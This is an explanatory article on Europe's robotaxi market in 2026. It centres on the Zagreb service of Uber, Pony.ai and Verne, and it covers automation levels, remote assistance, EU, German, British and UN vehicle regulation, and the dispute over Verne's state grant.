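# Europe's robotaxi race in 2026 and the Zagreb plan of Uber, Pony.ai and Verne

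## What counts as a robotaxi

A robotaxi is a car that drives itself and carries passengers who book a ride, usually through a phone app. Some robotaxis have an employee in the driving seat who can take over, and others leave the seat empty. By 2026 companies in the United States and China had thousands on the road, while Europe had very few. On 26 March 2026 the American ride-hailing company Uber, the Chinese self-driving developer Pony.ai and the Croatian robotaxi company Verne announced what they called Europe's first commercial robotaxi service, in Zagreb. Volkswagen, Mercedes-Benz and the Chinese developer Momenta were then testing or planning other services, and Tesla was seeking Dutch approval for a system that still needs an attentive driver.

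Almost any of these companies can find something it is first at, and the usual vocabulary makes the claims hard to compare. People use "self-driving" and "autonomous" both for cars with nobody at the wheel and for cars whose drivers must never look away. The industry takes its more careful terms from SAE International's *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021), which advises against both words. It also criticizes "robotic", as in "robotic taxi", because the word "conveys no useful information" about the vehicle.

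### Who watches the road, and who answers for a crash

SAE International, an association of engineers, sorts driving automation into levels from 0 to 5 according to how the human and the system divide the work of driving. This work covers steering, controlling speed, watching for hazards and responding to them, planning manoeuvres and signalling to others, but not choosing the destination.

At Level 2 the system steers and controls the speed, but the human must watch the road the whole time and immediately correct anything the system misses. A chart for the general public in SAE International's *SAE Update* (2022) states, "You are driving whenever these driver support features are engaged", even with feet off the pedals. Tesla's FSD Supervised is Level 2, however rarely its driver has to correct it.

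At Level 4 the system does all the driving within a defined set of conditions. If a computer fails, or the car is about to leave those conditions, the system must bring the car to a safe stop without human help, for instance by parking at the roadside with the hazard lights on. Nobody on board needs to watch the road or stay ready to take over. At Level 3 the system also drives, but a person must respond when it signals that it needs help. A Level 5 car could drive itself anywhere a competent human could drive.

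The conditions on a Level 4 system can cover road type, speed, weather and time of day. Passengers mostly notice the service area, the mapped streets where a robotaxi may pick them up, drive them and drop them off. A company may also leave out districts where it expects too little business, so the area's edges do not always mark the limits of the technology.

Responsibility for a crash follows the same division, though less neatly. Shi's *User-Centered Communication of Automated Driving to Promote Road Safety* explains that the person in the driving seat remains in charge of the driving when a Level 2 system is on. That person is therefore the first to answer for a mistake, much as in an ordinary car, although a manufacturer may still be liable for a defect. A driverless Level 4 car has no such person, so attention shifts to the owner and its insurer, the software developer, and possibly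 the employer of a remote worker who gave the car bad advice. National law determines which of them pays and whether anyone can be prosecuted. The SAE levels cannot settle these questions, because the standard describes them as "technical rather than legal".

A safety operator is a trained person who sits in the driving seat of a self-driving car and can take over. The operator watches the road just as a Level 2 driver does, but SAE International counts the car as Level 4 if its developer designed the system to drive without supervision. It expressly rejects relabelling a test car as Level 2 because somebody has to supervise it. The American legal scholar Bryant Walker Smith (2020), in *How Reporters Can Evaluate Automated Driving Announcements*, accepts that this is the correct reading of the standard but finds it confusing. He separates the "aspirational" level, which the developer hopes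 to reach, from the "functional" level at which the car runs today, so a Level 4 test car that needs an attentive operator is functionally Level 2.

Smith's distinction is more useful for comparing services because it concerns what the cars can do now. He argues that a developer who keeps operators on board is generally not yet confident that the cars are safe enough alone. He limits that inference to the United States, where he sees few other reasons to keep operators. It is weaker in Europe. According to AFP, Verne's plan to go driverless in Zagreb depended on regulatory approval, so an operator in the car there could reflect an authority's caution as well as the developer's. An empty driver's seat doesn't prove that a car is safe either. Smith compares it to climbing without a rope, which probably reveals more about the climber's confidence than their skill.

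### One ride, from booking to drop-off

The passenger enters a destination in the app, and the booking system assigns a car. In a launch video that the trade news site EVwire watched, the car in Zagreb arrived locked, and the passenger opened it by phone. Total Croatia News' *Zagreb Passengers Shower Praise on Verne Robotaxi Service* describes passengers then fastening their seatbelts and starting the journey. Waymo, the American robotaxi company owned by Google's parent Alphabet, uses much the same routine. According to Waymo's *Hailing your trip*, support staff call into the car if a passenger has boarded but not pressed the start button, so a human can be involved before the car moves.

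Once the car moves off, its sensors scan the street many times a second. The Zagreb cars carry cameras, lidar and radar. Cameras can read traffic lights and signs. Lidar uses laser pulses to measure shapes and distances precisely. Radar measures speed well and works better than the other two in rain and fog. Software combines the readings into a list of objects, each with a position, a speed and a probable type, such as a cyclist or a tram.

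The car must also determine its position. Between tall buildings, satellite positioning alone can be off by several metres, enough to place the car in the wrong lane. Many robotaxis therefore carry a detailed map of lanes, kerbs, junctions and traffic lights, prepared in advance. The software compares sensor data with the map to locate the car to within centimetres or tens of centimetres. Service areas have clear boundaries partly because a company that relies on such maps must survey new streets before it can serve them, and then keep the survey up to date.

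Next comes prediction. Suppose a cyclist ahead is approaching a parked van. The cyclist may swing out to pass it, or may brake and wait. The software assigns a probability to each of these paths, and does the same for the oncoming car and the pedestrian at the kerb. Planning then means choosing a path and a speed that leave enough room if the cyclist does swing out, obey the traffic rules and do not throw the passenger about. The car carries out the first fraction of a second of that plan, and the system calculates again with fresh readings. (Some developers train one neural network to do several of these jobs together, so the steps are not always separate pieces of software.)

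Sometimes the system can't find an acceptable path, for example because unannounced roadworks block the lane or an object in the road looks too big to drive over. The car stops and sends a request to an operations centre, where an employee looks through its cameras and suggests a way round or confirms that the object is an empty bag. This is remote assistance, and the car still does its own driving. SAE International distinguishes it from remote driving, in which a person elsewhere steers and brakes in real time.

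Companies are sensitive about how much their driverless cars depend on this help. Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026) says that its remote staff do not drive the cars or watch them continuously. They answer requests, and the driving system can reject their advice. In February 2026 Waymo had about 70 such people on duty at any time for 3,000 cars, which gave more than 400,000 rides a week. With one person for about every 43 cars, and less than two minutes of available staff time per ride, remote staff could not have been driving the fleet. These figures do not show how many rides needed help, though. The Office of Senator Edward J. Markey reported in *Remote Back Seat Operators* (2026) that all seven American companies it had asked, including Waymo and Tesla, refused to disclose how often their staff step in.

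Markey is a critic of the industry, but two details in his office's report are hard to dismiss. Tesla told the senator that its remote staff can take control of a car and drive it at up to 10 miles per hour (16 km/h), which is remote driving by SAE International's definition. Federal investigators found that a Waymo car had illegally passed a school bus that had its stop sign out, after relying on wrong information from a remote employee. The car's ability to reject bad advice did not prevent this. That is not very surprising, because a car requests help when its own reading of the scene is in doubt, which makes it harder to check someone else's.

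At the end of the ride, the car looks for a legal stopping place, which may be some doors from the destination. The passenger gets out, the app takes the fare, and the car leaves for its next booking or for a depot where staff charge and clean it. People outside the company may also have to step in. After a shooting in the United States, a police officer got into a Waymo car and, in contact with the company, took nearly a minute to switch off the driving system and drive the car into a garage, according to Axios' *Shooting chaos puts spotlight on Waymo's remote human operators* (2026). "Driverless" therefore means only that nobody sits in the driving seat, and staff may still watch or help from a distance.

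### Three roles in one service

A robotaxi service needs a company that supplies the driving technology (software, sensors and computers). It also needs a fleet operator to run, charge, clean and supervise the cars, and often to own them. SAE International's list of fleet work includes checking that each car is fit for service, dealing with breakdowns and answering to the police. Finally, the service needs a booking app to find passengers, take payment and handle complaints.

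Waymo does almost everything itself where it takes bookings through its own app. In Zagreb, by contrast, Pony.ai supplies the technology, Verne owns and runs the cars, and Uber offers the rides in its app, according to The Next Web's *Uber's first European AV rides go live in Zagreb*.

The three roles are easy to split among companies because each needs different assets. Driving technology takes years of research and extensive test driving. Running a fleet takes depots, local staff and a working relationship with the city, and an app is worth little without many customers. A company that fills all three roles keeps the whole fare and controls every part of the service, but it must build everything again in each new city. A developer that supplies only the technology can enter a foreign market much faster, but must share the fare and rely on partners. Splitting the work can also make it unclear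 who is responsible for what. For example, remote assistance could be the job of the developer, which knows the software best, or of the fleet operator, which knows the streets.

Three partners can each announce the same ten cars, so one fleet can produce several claims. A ride may also be Uber's first in Europe even if other companies have already offered robotaxi rides there.

### Five questions for anyone who claims to be first

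Smith wrote his article to help journalists test announcements of this kind, and his shorter web version, *Questions to Ask About AV Announcements*, lists eighteen questions. Five questions are enough to sort most claims to be first: whether riders pay, whether anyone can book, whether someone is in the driving seat, how large the service area is, and how many cars run. The first three come more or less directly from Smith. The other two are about scale, which he covers indirectly by asking about the driving environment and the number of cars per person monitoring them.

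A service is usually called "commercial" if passengers pay for it, even if the fares do not cover its costs. Early passengers in Zagreb paid a promotional fare of €1.99 a ride, and a safety operator was also in the car. Smith doubts the economics of any service that carries a safety operator, since a conventional vehicle with a driver could do the same job.

In its early weeks, Verne's Zagreb service was open only to people the company had admitted. Tech.eu's *Verne launches Europe's first commercial robotaxi service in Zagreb* (2026) reported on 8 April that members of the public could now book and pay for a ride. Total Croatia News reported around 300 active users in the early weeks, chosen from people who had joined the waiting list early, with about 4,000 on the list.

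Whether someone is in the driving seat matters most for judging the technology, and Smith wants reporters to state this in the first paragraph of any news story. If the seat is empty, it also matters whether the company has put an operator in the passenger seat or in a car behind.

Area and fleet size are useful but imperfect measures of whether a service has grown beyond a demonstration. Areas are hard to compare because ten square kilometres of old town, with trams and delivery vans, may be harder to drive than fifty of wide suburban road. Fleet size is easier to compare. The Zagreb service opened with ten cars, which a small team can look after individually, but nobody can run Waymo's 3,000 that way.

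Two companies can both be right when they claim to be first. In an invented example, Alder and Birch operate in different cities of a country that has never had a robotaxi. Alder opens in March and Birch in June, so Alder is the first in the country and Birch is the first in its city.

| | Alder, from March | Birch, from June |
|---|---|---|
| Do riders pay? | Yes, normal taxi fares | No |
| Can anyone book? | Yes | No, 200 invited users |
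| Is someone in the driving seat? | Yes, a safety operator | No |
| How large is the service area? | 90 square kilometres | 6 square kilometres |
| How many cars run? | 12 | 4 |

Alder announces the country's first commercial robotaxi service. Three months later, Birch announces the country's first driverless one. Both claims are true, though someone who reads only the headlines may suspect that one company is lying. People pay for Alder's rides, but its cars still need a person at the wheel. Birch's cars run with nobody at the wheel, but only on a few streets and for passengers the company chose. Nobody in the country yet runs a driverless car that any paying customer can book, so Alder, Birch or a third company could still be the first to do that.

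In April 2026, Verne claimed that its Zagreb service, which had operators on board, was Europe's first commercial robotaxi service. In September, Popa (2026), in *Europe's first truly driverless robotaxi is running in Croatia, on Chinese software*, credited Pony.ai and Verne with the continent's first fully driverless passenger rides, on the same service. The driver's seat was now empty, but only invited passengers could ride, according to a Slovenian report published a day later, Avto-magazin's *Zagreb naredil velik korak proti robotaksijem* (2026).

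## European law on self-driving cars, 2021 to 2026

A company that wants to run robotaxis in the EU needs three permissions, and no single office grants all of them.

| Permission | Who grants it | Where it is valid |
|---|---|---|
| Approval of the car and its driving system | A national vehicle authority, applying EU rules | The whole EU |
| Use of public roads without a driver | National or regional government, sometimes street by street | One country, or part of it |
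| Carrying passengers for money | Usually a city or regional transport authority | That authority's own district |

The car itself needs a type approval, a certificate that covers every car built to the same design. A maker can apply to any member state's vehicle authority, such as the RDW in the Netherlands or the Federal Motor Transport Authority (KBA) in Germany, and the other states must accept the certificate. But EU law leaves permission to use the roads and to carry passengers to the member states. Verne therefore had to deal with Croatian law and Zagreb's city rules, and a company that expands from Zagreb to Munich must apply for both permissions again.

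Rules on road use have been a particular obstacle. The 1968 Vienna Convention on Road Traffic, which binds most European countries, requires every moving vehicle to have a driver. Since July 2022, an amendment has let an automated driving system meet this requirement, but only where a country's own law provides for it, and few countries have such a law. In *Authorisation of self-driving vehicles in the European Union*, Barbara Bonte (2026), a Belgian member of the European Parliament, asked the European Commission, the EU's executive, why Europe was lagging behind. The Commission replied in January 2026 that type approval for highly automated vehicles already existed, but that few member states had matching traffic rules.

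### Germany's law of 2021

In July 2021, before the treaty changed, Germany amended its Road Traffic Act to allow Level 4 cars in regular service with nobody at the wheel, within approved operating areas. The KBA grants a permit for the car. An authority in the federal state concerned then approves the area, after checking that the streets suit what the car can do. Anyone who sells rides also needs a licence under the Passenger Transport Act.

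The law requires a "technical supervisor" instead of a driver. The supervisor may sit in an operations centre and assist cars remotely. The supervisor does not have to watch each car continuously, but must be able to switch off the driving system and approve a manoeuvre that a stuck car proposes. A car that loses its radio link must stop itself safely. The car's registered keeper, in practice often the fleet operator, must maintain it and hold insurance that also covers the supervisor.

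In an unavoidable crash, the law requires the software to put human life above everything else. If every option endangers someone, the software may not choose between people based on their personal characteristics.

Legal permission did not quickly lead to services. By Popa's account, Europe's first fully driverless robotaxi rides took place in Croatia in September 2026, more than five years after the German law took effect. This delay suggests that the law alone does not explain Europe's slow start.

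### What a maker must prove under EU rules

*Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426*, adopted in August 2022, sets common EU rules for approving the driving systems of fully automated vehicles. It covers robotaxis and other vehicles that carry people or goods within a predefined area, vehicles on fixed routes, and cars that park themselves. The rest of the car needs approval too, and many of the ordinary rules assume a driver. A companion act, *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2022/2236*, therefore sets requirements for fully automated vehicles built in small series.

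The maker has to show that its driving system is free of "unreasonable safety risks" to passengers and other road users. For each traffic situation that the car will meet, such as a pedestrian stepping out or another car cutting in, the maker identifies the hazards and explains how the design deals with them. It also supplies results from simulations and real driving, along with evidence that the simulations are realistic. The vehicle authority, or a testing organisation working for it, assesses this file and tests the car.

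The maker also needs a safety management system, meaning fixed procedures and clear responsibilities for finding and correcting dangers throughout the life of the driving system. Once the cars are in use, the maker must report on how they perform.

So much documentation is needed partly because test drives can expose a bad system but cannot confirm that a good one meets a strict safety target. An annex to the regulation suggests an indicative target of one death per ten million hours of operation. Ten cars driving twelve hours a day would need about 228 years to accumulate that many hours, and even completing them once without a death would prove little.

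The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/481* (2026), an amendment of March 2026, includes a rule that matters for services shared by several companies, like the one in Zagreb. A maker seeking EU approval must have arrangements, such as contracts, with every organisation involved in developing, building or deploying the driving system, so that the maker's safety management covers their work too.

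### The limit of 1,500 cars

Since 2022, this approval route has allowed at most 1,500 new registrations of each vehicle type per year in the EU. It does not cap total fleet size, so a company could reach 3,000 cars, the size of Waymo's fleet in early 2026, by registering one type over two years or two types in a single year.

The Commission has repeatedly missed its dates for lifting the production limit. In 2022 it intended to adopt requirements for unlimited production by July 2024. In a written answer of May 2025, it said it planned to lift the limit for automated valet parking that year and for the other uses by 2026 (European Commission, 2025). It lifted the limit for valet parking in March 2026, for cars that park themselves at no more than 30 km/h. That change left robotaxis under the limit, and no later act appears to have exempted them by early December 2026.

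It is less clear how much this has mattered. In its reply to Bonte, the Commission described the limit as the biggest remaining barrier for highly automated vehicles, but added that it was far above current levels of deployment. No European service was near it, and the one in Zagreb had ten cars. But manufacturers plan years ahead. Bitkom, Germany's digital industry association, argued in *Small Series Limitation for Automated Vehicles* that the limit "threatens to hamper innovation", and asked for a higher limit and a timetable for ending it. The timetable was probably the more useful request, since a company can hardly justify a production line for Europe without knowing when it will be allowed to sell the vehicles.

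### Test permits and the person in the driving seat

A company can start testing on public roads long before it has full approval. It typically takes a car with ordinary type approval, adds its own sensors and computers, and asks the national authorities for a test permit, which exempts the car from some of the usual rules. The permit may restrict the car to certain roads and a limited period. If the authorities allow the car to carry passengers, the test can closely resemble a robotaxi service.

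Such permits usually require a safety operator because the authority has not yet seen the proof needed for full approval, which the test is partly meant to gather. Until then, the authority relies on a person who can take over the car and be held responsible as its driver under existing traffic law. German law explicitly distinguishes testing from full approval by requiring the technical supervisor to be on site and watch the car throughout a test.

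EU and German law did not require a safety driver on board in June 2026, although an AFP report that month, Tuoi Tre News' *Europe opening up to self-driving taxis* (2026), said that European regulations did. The report's claim was broadly true of most trials at the time, but the requirement generally comes from the national permit, so the authority that issued the permit can also drop it.

A test permit is valid only in the country that grants it. The Commission acknowledged to Bonte that companies testing in several member states need several approvals, each based on exemptions from different national rules.

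### Britain's Act of 2024

Britain is outside the EU's approval system and wrote its own law. The Automated Vehicles Act, which Parliament passed in May 2024, lets the government authorise a car as self-driving if it can drive safely and legally without anyone monitoring it. The safety principles under the Act must aim for self-driving cars to be at least as safe as "careful and competent" human drivers. This is stricter than matching the average driver, since the average includes people who are drunk, tired or looking at their phones.

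The Act also makes a company, the "authorised self-driving entity", responsible for how each authorised car drives. A person in the driving seat cannot be prosecuted for the car's driving while the system is in control. A licensed operator must oversee any journey made with nobody in the driving seat.

The government planned to have this whole system working in the second half of 2027. In June 2025 it decided to bring one part forward to spring 2026, the permits for automated passenger services, so that companies could run small taxi-like and bus-like pilots without a safety operator. (Companies could already test with an operator in Britain without any special permit, provided the car was roadworthy and insured.)

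The new permit takes the place of a taxi, private hire or bus licence, all of which are designed for services with a human driver whom the authorities can vet. In England the transport secretary grants it, but a taxi-like service also needs the consent of the local licensing authority, which in London is Transport for London. A permit can last up to five years. Before granting one, the government must consider what would be learned from the pilot about serving older and disabled passengers. The permit does not exempt the car from vehicle construction or traffic rules.

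### Luxembourg and Geneva, June 2026

On 8 June 2026, 18 EU member states, including Croatia and Germany, signed a declaration on large cross-border testbeds, where companies would test services on public roads under coordinated rules. The European Commission's *EU Ministers back cross-border initiative for autonomous vehicle testbeds* (2026) presents the declaration as a step towards commercial deployment.

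The Council of the EU's *EU Large-Scale Cross-Border Testbed initiative for autonomous vehicles* (2026) describes the plan's two strands. In the first, governments will look for common minimum criteria for admitting vehicles and try to recognise each other's approvals. In the second, national, regional and local authorities will coordinate the planning, financing and tendering of services. The EU also offered €20 million for digital infrastructure.

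AFP's report in Tuoi Tre News said the testbed would spare companies from seeking approval country by country, but mutual recognition was still only an aim. The declaration, which Germany, France and Luxembourg drafted, is not binding, as electrive's *17 EU member states eye 'cross-border' autonomous driving tests* (2026) pointed out, and signing it gave no company a permit.

The group also focuses less on robotaxis than on public transport, freight and logistics, the uses named in the Council's note. This reflects a disagreement, which AFP also described, between companies that want to run robotaxis in dense, profitable city centres and the many politicians who would rather have them in suburbs and rural areas with few buses. Still, by the end of September Spain, Portugal, Slovakia and Norway had joined, bringing the group to 22 countries, according to The Brussels Times' *EU ramps up autonomous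 vehicle trials with new multi-country partnership* (2026).

The more consequential decision came on 24 June, when the United Nations forum on vehicle standards in Geneva adopted the first global rules for fully automated driving after about ten years of drafting. EU vehicle law already uses the forum's regulations for many of its technical requirements, including those for steering and brakes.

The forum adopted the same rules twice because countries belong to two different treaties, according to *First global rules adopted for self-driving cars*, an AFP report published by CTV News. Under a 1958 agreement with 62 parties, once one country approves a vehicle, it can be sold in the others without further checks. The United States, Canada and China belong instead to a 1998 agreement that does not provide for mutual recognition. A Chinese developer such as Pony.ai therefore can't use a Chinese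 certificate in Europe, but a European authority could approve a car with its technology, and that approval would apply across the 1958 group. This group's version of the rules is UN Regulation No. 185, according to GlobalAutoRegs (2026).

Both versions rest on a "safety case". *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), by the law firm Sidley, defines this as a structured, evidence-based argument that the vehicle is safe enough to put on the market, rather than a single pass mark. Many of the requirements for makers resemble the EU rules of 2022. According to UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026), the system must drive at least as well as a competent human, and the car must store safety data for investigators.

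The forum also amended about 90 older regulations so that they can apply to cars without a steering wheel or pedals. The Geneva amendments may prove the most useful part for the EU, because they should make it easier for the Commission to lift the limit for robotaxis. When it lifted the limit for valet parking, one of its reasons was that UN rules on steering and brakes had been updated to cover the technology.

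None of this was in force for European approvals by early December 2026. UN News expected the rules to take effect about a month after the vote, but François Guichard, secretary of the working party that prepared them, told AFP that he expected January 2027. His date fits the 1958 agreement, which gives countries six months to object to a new regulation. Even then, the UN rules will cover only the vehicle, not road use or licences to carry passengers.

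### Approval first, or checks afterwards

In the EU, an authority must approve a car before it goes on the road. In the United States, makers certify their own cars and the regulator checks them once they are in use, as RDW explained when it approved Tesla's Level 2 system.

The gap is wider for driving software than for ordinary parts. American federal standards cover parts such as brakes, lights and airbags, but no federal examiner has to approve the software's driving before the car goes into service. A company can put its driving system into a conventional car that meets the standards, and federal regulators can investigate and demand a recall if they find a defect. The American system is still less open than "self-certification" suggests, because some states require permission in advance. California, for example, requires one permit for driverless cars and another for carrying paying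 passengers.

Waymo's school-bus case is an example of checking afterwards, because federal investigators examined the mistake once it had happened. Under prior approval, an examiner could have asked beforehand how the car and its remote staff would handle such a situation, but might not have thought to.

Complaints that European rules cause delay come mainly from industry, with some support from politicians. Marcus Bollig of the VDA, the German carmakers' association, said in All About Industries' *Autonomous Driving* that it was "long overdue" for Europe's rules to keep pace with the technology. France's planning commissioner, Clément Beaune, has accused the EU of "lagging behind". Hervé de Tréglodé, a specialist, told AFP in a report carried by Tuoi Tre News that companies in the United States and China, unlike those in Europe, continue after six months of testing, remove the safety driver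 and invest heavily. He blamed strict safety rules, but also Europe's strong public transport, which changes to vehicle law would not affect.

The authorities are the main defenders of caution. RDW presents advance approval as part of putting safety first, and Richard Damm, who chaired the UN working party, insisted that its rules were "not a compromise on safety". The FIA, the international federation of motoring organisations, went further in *First UN Global Regulations on Automated Driving Systems Adopted* (2026), warning against treating even the new rules as "definitive validation of this technology". Software is a particularly good reason for caution because a fault in a driving system can be present in every car of a fleet on the same day, whereas a bad driver endangers only the people around one car. Whatever its cost to industry, the limit of 1,500 registrations also caps how many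 people an undiscovered fault can affect.

Neither side can quantify its case. Europe has had too few robotaxis for anyone to count the crashes that prior approval prevented. Delay may also lead to deaths if robotaxis turn out to be safer than human drivers. Bonte mentioned road safety among the benefits she thought Europe was missing.

But the industry is asking for less than its complaints suggest. Bollig asked for harmonised procedures and wider mutual recognition of approvals, and did not ask for American self-certification. In University of Warwick's *First-ever global rules for automated vehicles announced at UN* (2026), Siddartha Khastgir, a specialist in the safety of automated vehicles, welcomed the UN rules because fragmented national approaches had made extra work for developers. Regulators can require a company to prove its car safe once without making it repeat much of the work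 in every country, and that repetition is the hardest requirement to defend on safety grounds.

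## Verne before the announcement, 2019 to March 2026

Verne grew out of the Rimac group, the Croatian company behind the Nevera electric hypercar. Mate Rimac, the group's founder, started Verne with two colleagues from the group, Marko Pejković and Adriano Mudri (Mobileye, 2024). Pejković became chief executive, and Mudri, who had designed the Nevera, became chief designer. The project began in 2019, and the company called itself Project 3 Mobility until 2024, when it presented its first car.

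In July 2021, the European Commission approved Croatia's recovery plan, a national programme of reforms and investments that the EU helps to pay for. Rimac Automobili announced that it would receive €200 million from the plan to develop a driverless taxi, according to IntelliNews' *EU to grant Croatia's Rimac Automobili €200mn to develop driverless taxi*. That year Mate Rimac, its founder, appeared at his campus with Ursula von der Leyen, the Commission's president, and promised Zagreb a fleet of Level 5 cars by 2024, with no steering wheel or pedals. A Level 5 car must be able to drive itself anywhere, and no company had built one. The Recursive's *Will European Robotaxi Dream Survive Its Own Hype?* traces much of the later trouble to this promise.

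### What the grant was for

Croatia needed the Commission's permission to subsidise a single company on this scale. On 25 May 2023, the Commission approved a grant of up to €179.5 million that would cover around 45% of the eligible costs, according to its press release, carried by IEU Monitoring (2023).

Lexxion's *A Research Project Based on Collaboration with a Research Organisation* reproduces long extracts from the decision. The grant was for research and prototypes, which the company would develop with the University of Zagreb's faculty of electrical engineering and computing. Eligible costs were between €300 million and €400 million (the Commission published only ranges) and excluded an assembly line. If the wider project earned more than its business plan had forecast, the company would have to repay 60% of the difference.

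The Commission justified the subsidy by arguing that the project would not happen without it. The business plan showed a loss of €200–300 million in present value. Several private equity and venture capital funds had declined to invest, and others seemed willing to invest only after the grant was paid out. The Commission also thought it "implausible" that the company would attempt anything smaller or less ambitious.

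In April 2026 Verne started a less ambitious service, using another company's cars and driving system. This suggests that a Zagreb robotaxi service never depended on inventing a Level 5 car. It does not quite prove the Commission wrong, because nobody knows whether Verne would have lasted until 2026, or found its investors, without the grant.

Private money was supposed to cover the larger share of the funding. In 2023 Pejković promised at least another €350 million of the company's own capital before launch, according to ICE, the Italian trade agency. The Korean carmaker Kia was already a shareholder, and the EU Urban Mobility Observatory's *European Commission approves €179.5 million state aid to robo-taxi project* (2023) mentioned other possible investors in Europe and the Middle East.

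Much less had arrived by November 2025, when 32cars.ru's *Verne showcases 60 autonomous cars in Zagreb, eyes 2026 launch* (2025) put private capital at €104 million. The backers then included Rimac's company, Kia and the Saudi investment firm Jameel, according to *Check Mate, Elon* (2025). Uber said in March 2026 that it intended to invest too. By October the private total exceeded €150 million, Pejković told the Croatian news agency Hina (Mrazović, *Volan ostaje, vozača nema*, 2026). He was then preparing a much larger funding round to pay for expansion to other cities.

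### The two-seater of 2024

On 26 June 2024 the company presented its car at the Rimac campus outside Zagreb and took the name Verne, after the novelist Jules Verne. The car was a small electric two-seater with no steering wheel, pedals or driver's seat, which left the whole cabin for passengers. Domus' *Rimac to launch the Verne self-dricing robotaxi in Europe in 2026* (2024) describes a 43-inch display, 17 speakers, and an app that let passengers set the temperature and lighting. Rimac nevertheless promised a service "affordable for all".

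Verne planned to use Mobileye Drive, a driving system from the Israeli company Mobileye, which supplies driver assistance to many carmakers. OECD's *Rimac to launch Verne autonomous robo-taxi in Europe by 2026* (2024) lists lidar and cameras among the system's sensors. As Nobilo (2024) explained in *Sigurnost u prometu*, Mobileye develops separate systems for perceiving the surroundings, so that cameras, radar and lidar can each supply what the car needs to drive. The usual practice is to merge all sensor readings into one picture. If one of Mobileye's systems misses a pedestrian, another may still detect the person.

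Verne planned to build the cars in Croatia and to charge, clean and repair them at bases it called "Motherships", according to The Drive's *Rimac's Robotaxi Looks Awesome*. It would launch in Zagreb in 2026, then in eleven other cities. Domus reported that Verne had already "secured agreements" with these eleven. Almost two years later, Balkan Green Energy News (2026) reported only that Verne was discussing permits with eleven cities in the EU, Britain and the Middle East.

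The presentation went badly. Rimac twice used the app to call the car to the stage, and it did not come, according to Total Croatia News' *Mate Rimac Explains How Verne Robotaxis Were Developed*. The Recursive's editor, who was there, saw a man in the front row trying to get the car moving with a joystick. A failed demonstration is weak evidence about a car that was still two years from service, but the joystick was more damaging because the audience had come to see a car that drove itself.

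### Sixty prototypes and a factory

Verne's dates kept moving.

| | First date | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Robotaxi service in Zagreb | 2024 | Verne moved it to 2026 and opened in April 2026, with Chinese cars |
| Sixty prototypes of the two-seater | First quarter of 2024 | The deadline moved to April 2025 and then again; Croatian authorities confirmed the prototypes in late 2025 |
| End of the grant project | 31 March 2026 | The transport ministry extended it to 31 August 2026 |

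Work began in early 2025 on a factory in Lučko, on the edge of Zagreb, that would make only robotaxis. Verne financed it privately. At the end of March the company announced that it was mapping Zagreb's roads and making test drives, according to Lider's *Robotaxis Arrive in Europe in 2026* (2025). The factory was still under construction in September.

In late November Verne announced that it had built and tested sixty prototypes at a temporary workshop in Sveta Nedelja, rather than in the new factory. 32cars.ru described them as a fleet of sixty autonomous cars already running trials on the streets of Zagreb, but Rimac said the prototypes were at various stages of development and were used for crash tests, wind tunnel tests, and checks of comfort, vibration, durability and energy consumption.

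The Croatian Vehicle Centre confirmed only that the sixty prototypes existed and that somebody else had carried out certain tests on them, according to Simmonds (2025), in *Robotaxis to Drive on Zagreb's Roads Next Year?*. It did not test the driving system. The prototypes are therefore decent evidence that Verne could engineer a car, but almost no evidence of whether the car could drive itself.

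The Croatian government had its own reason to want the prototypes finished, because they were one of seventeen targets that Croatia had to meet before it could request an instalment of about €897 million from the EU, ten times the sum that Verne had drawn. Simmonds reports that the contract also required a Level 5 car by the beginning of 2026, with 50 to 100 in Zagreb.

### From Mobileye to Pony.ai

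The plan that Verne, Uber and Pony.ai announced on 26 March 2026 used Pony.ai's driving system in the Arcfox Alpha T5, an electric SUV from the Chinese carmaker BAIC. Tests with the car had already begun in Zagreb, according to The Next Web (2026). Verne must have chosen Pony.ai between June 2024 and March 2026, but neither Verne nor Mobileye appears to have given a date or a reason. EVWire's *Uber to invest in Verne* offered only a "gut feeling" that Verne was dropping Mobileye. It remains unclear whose system the two-seater would use now.

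The Recursive says Verne decided in 2025 to buy its driving technology from outside. But Mobileye's role was public a year earlier, so the 2025 change was from one outside supplier to another. Filip Cindrić, Verne's director of operations, told Mrazović that the company will not develop its own system because it expects all such systems to become more or less alike. It would rather work on what passengers do during the ride, such as watching films. If Verne expects the systems to be so similar, it has little reason to stay with one supplier.

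Verne also had a practical reason to prefer the Arcfox, though it has not confirmed that this was why it chose the car. European authorities usually want a safety operator on board at first, and an operator needs a steering wheel and a brake. Verne's two-seater has neither, so the company could hardly have launched with it under those conditions. Pony.ai offered a finished car with ordinary controls, and Verne had promised a service in 2026.

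Road to Autonomy's *Verne, Pony AI and Uber, A Marriage of Convenience?* suggests that Verne may have had another motive for the partnership, to satisfy the terms of its grant. The grant documents asked for autonomous driving technology and a mobility platform, and Pony.ai and Uber could supply one each. The timing is consistent with this motive, since the partners made their announcement five days before the grant project was due to end. But Verne obtained an extension anyway, and its final claim in September charged no new costs to the grant. Verne therefore doesn't seem to have used the partnership to satisfy the grant's terms, even if that was the original motive.

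### The dispute over €89.7 million

Croatian critics objected to the grant from the start because the government had awarded it without a public tender. The government replied that the project was of strategic national interest. After the failed presentation of 2024, many people asked why a company whose car would not move had been given so much EU taxpayers' money, and some called Rimac a "fog seller", a Croatian expression for someone who sells empty promises. In March 2026, The Recursive did not object to buying foreign technology, but criticized Verne for winning public money for a home-grown breakthrough, then assembling a service from other companies' parts and quietly lowering its aim from Level 5 to Level 4.

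How much Verne must repay depends on how much of its costs were accepted under the grant. In July 2023 it received an advance of €89.7 million, half the maximum grant, and then had to submit its costs to SAFU, Croatia's Central Finance and Contracting Agency for EU Programmes and Projects. By the end of August 2026 SAFU had accepted costs of €17.1 million, which justified €8.77 million of the advance, according to Glas Slavonije's *Što se događa s Rimčevim projektom robotaksija?* (2026). At that rate, Verne would have needed about €175 million of accepted costs to keep the whole advance.

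SAFU said Verne must return any part of the advance it could not justify with accepted costs. Verne might also have to return some of the rest, depending on how far it had met the project's targets. The project ended on 30 August and could not be extended further because the EU was closing the whole recovery fund to new results the next day.

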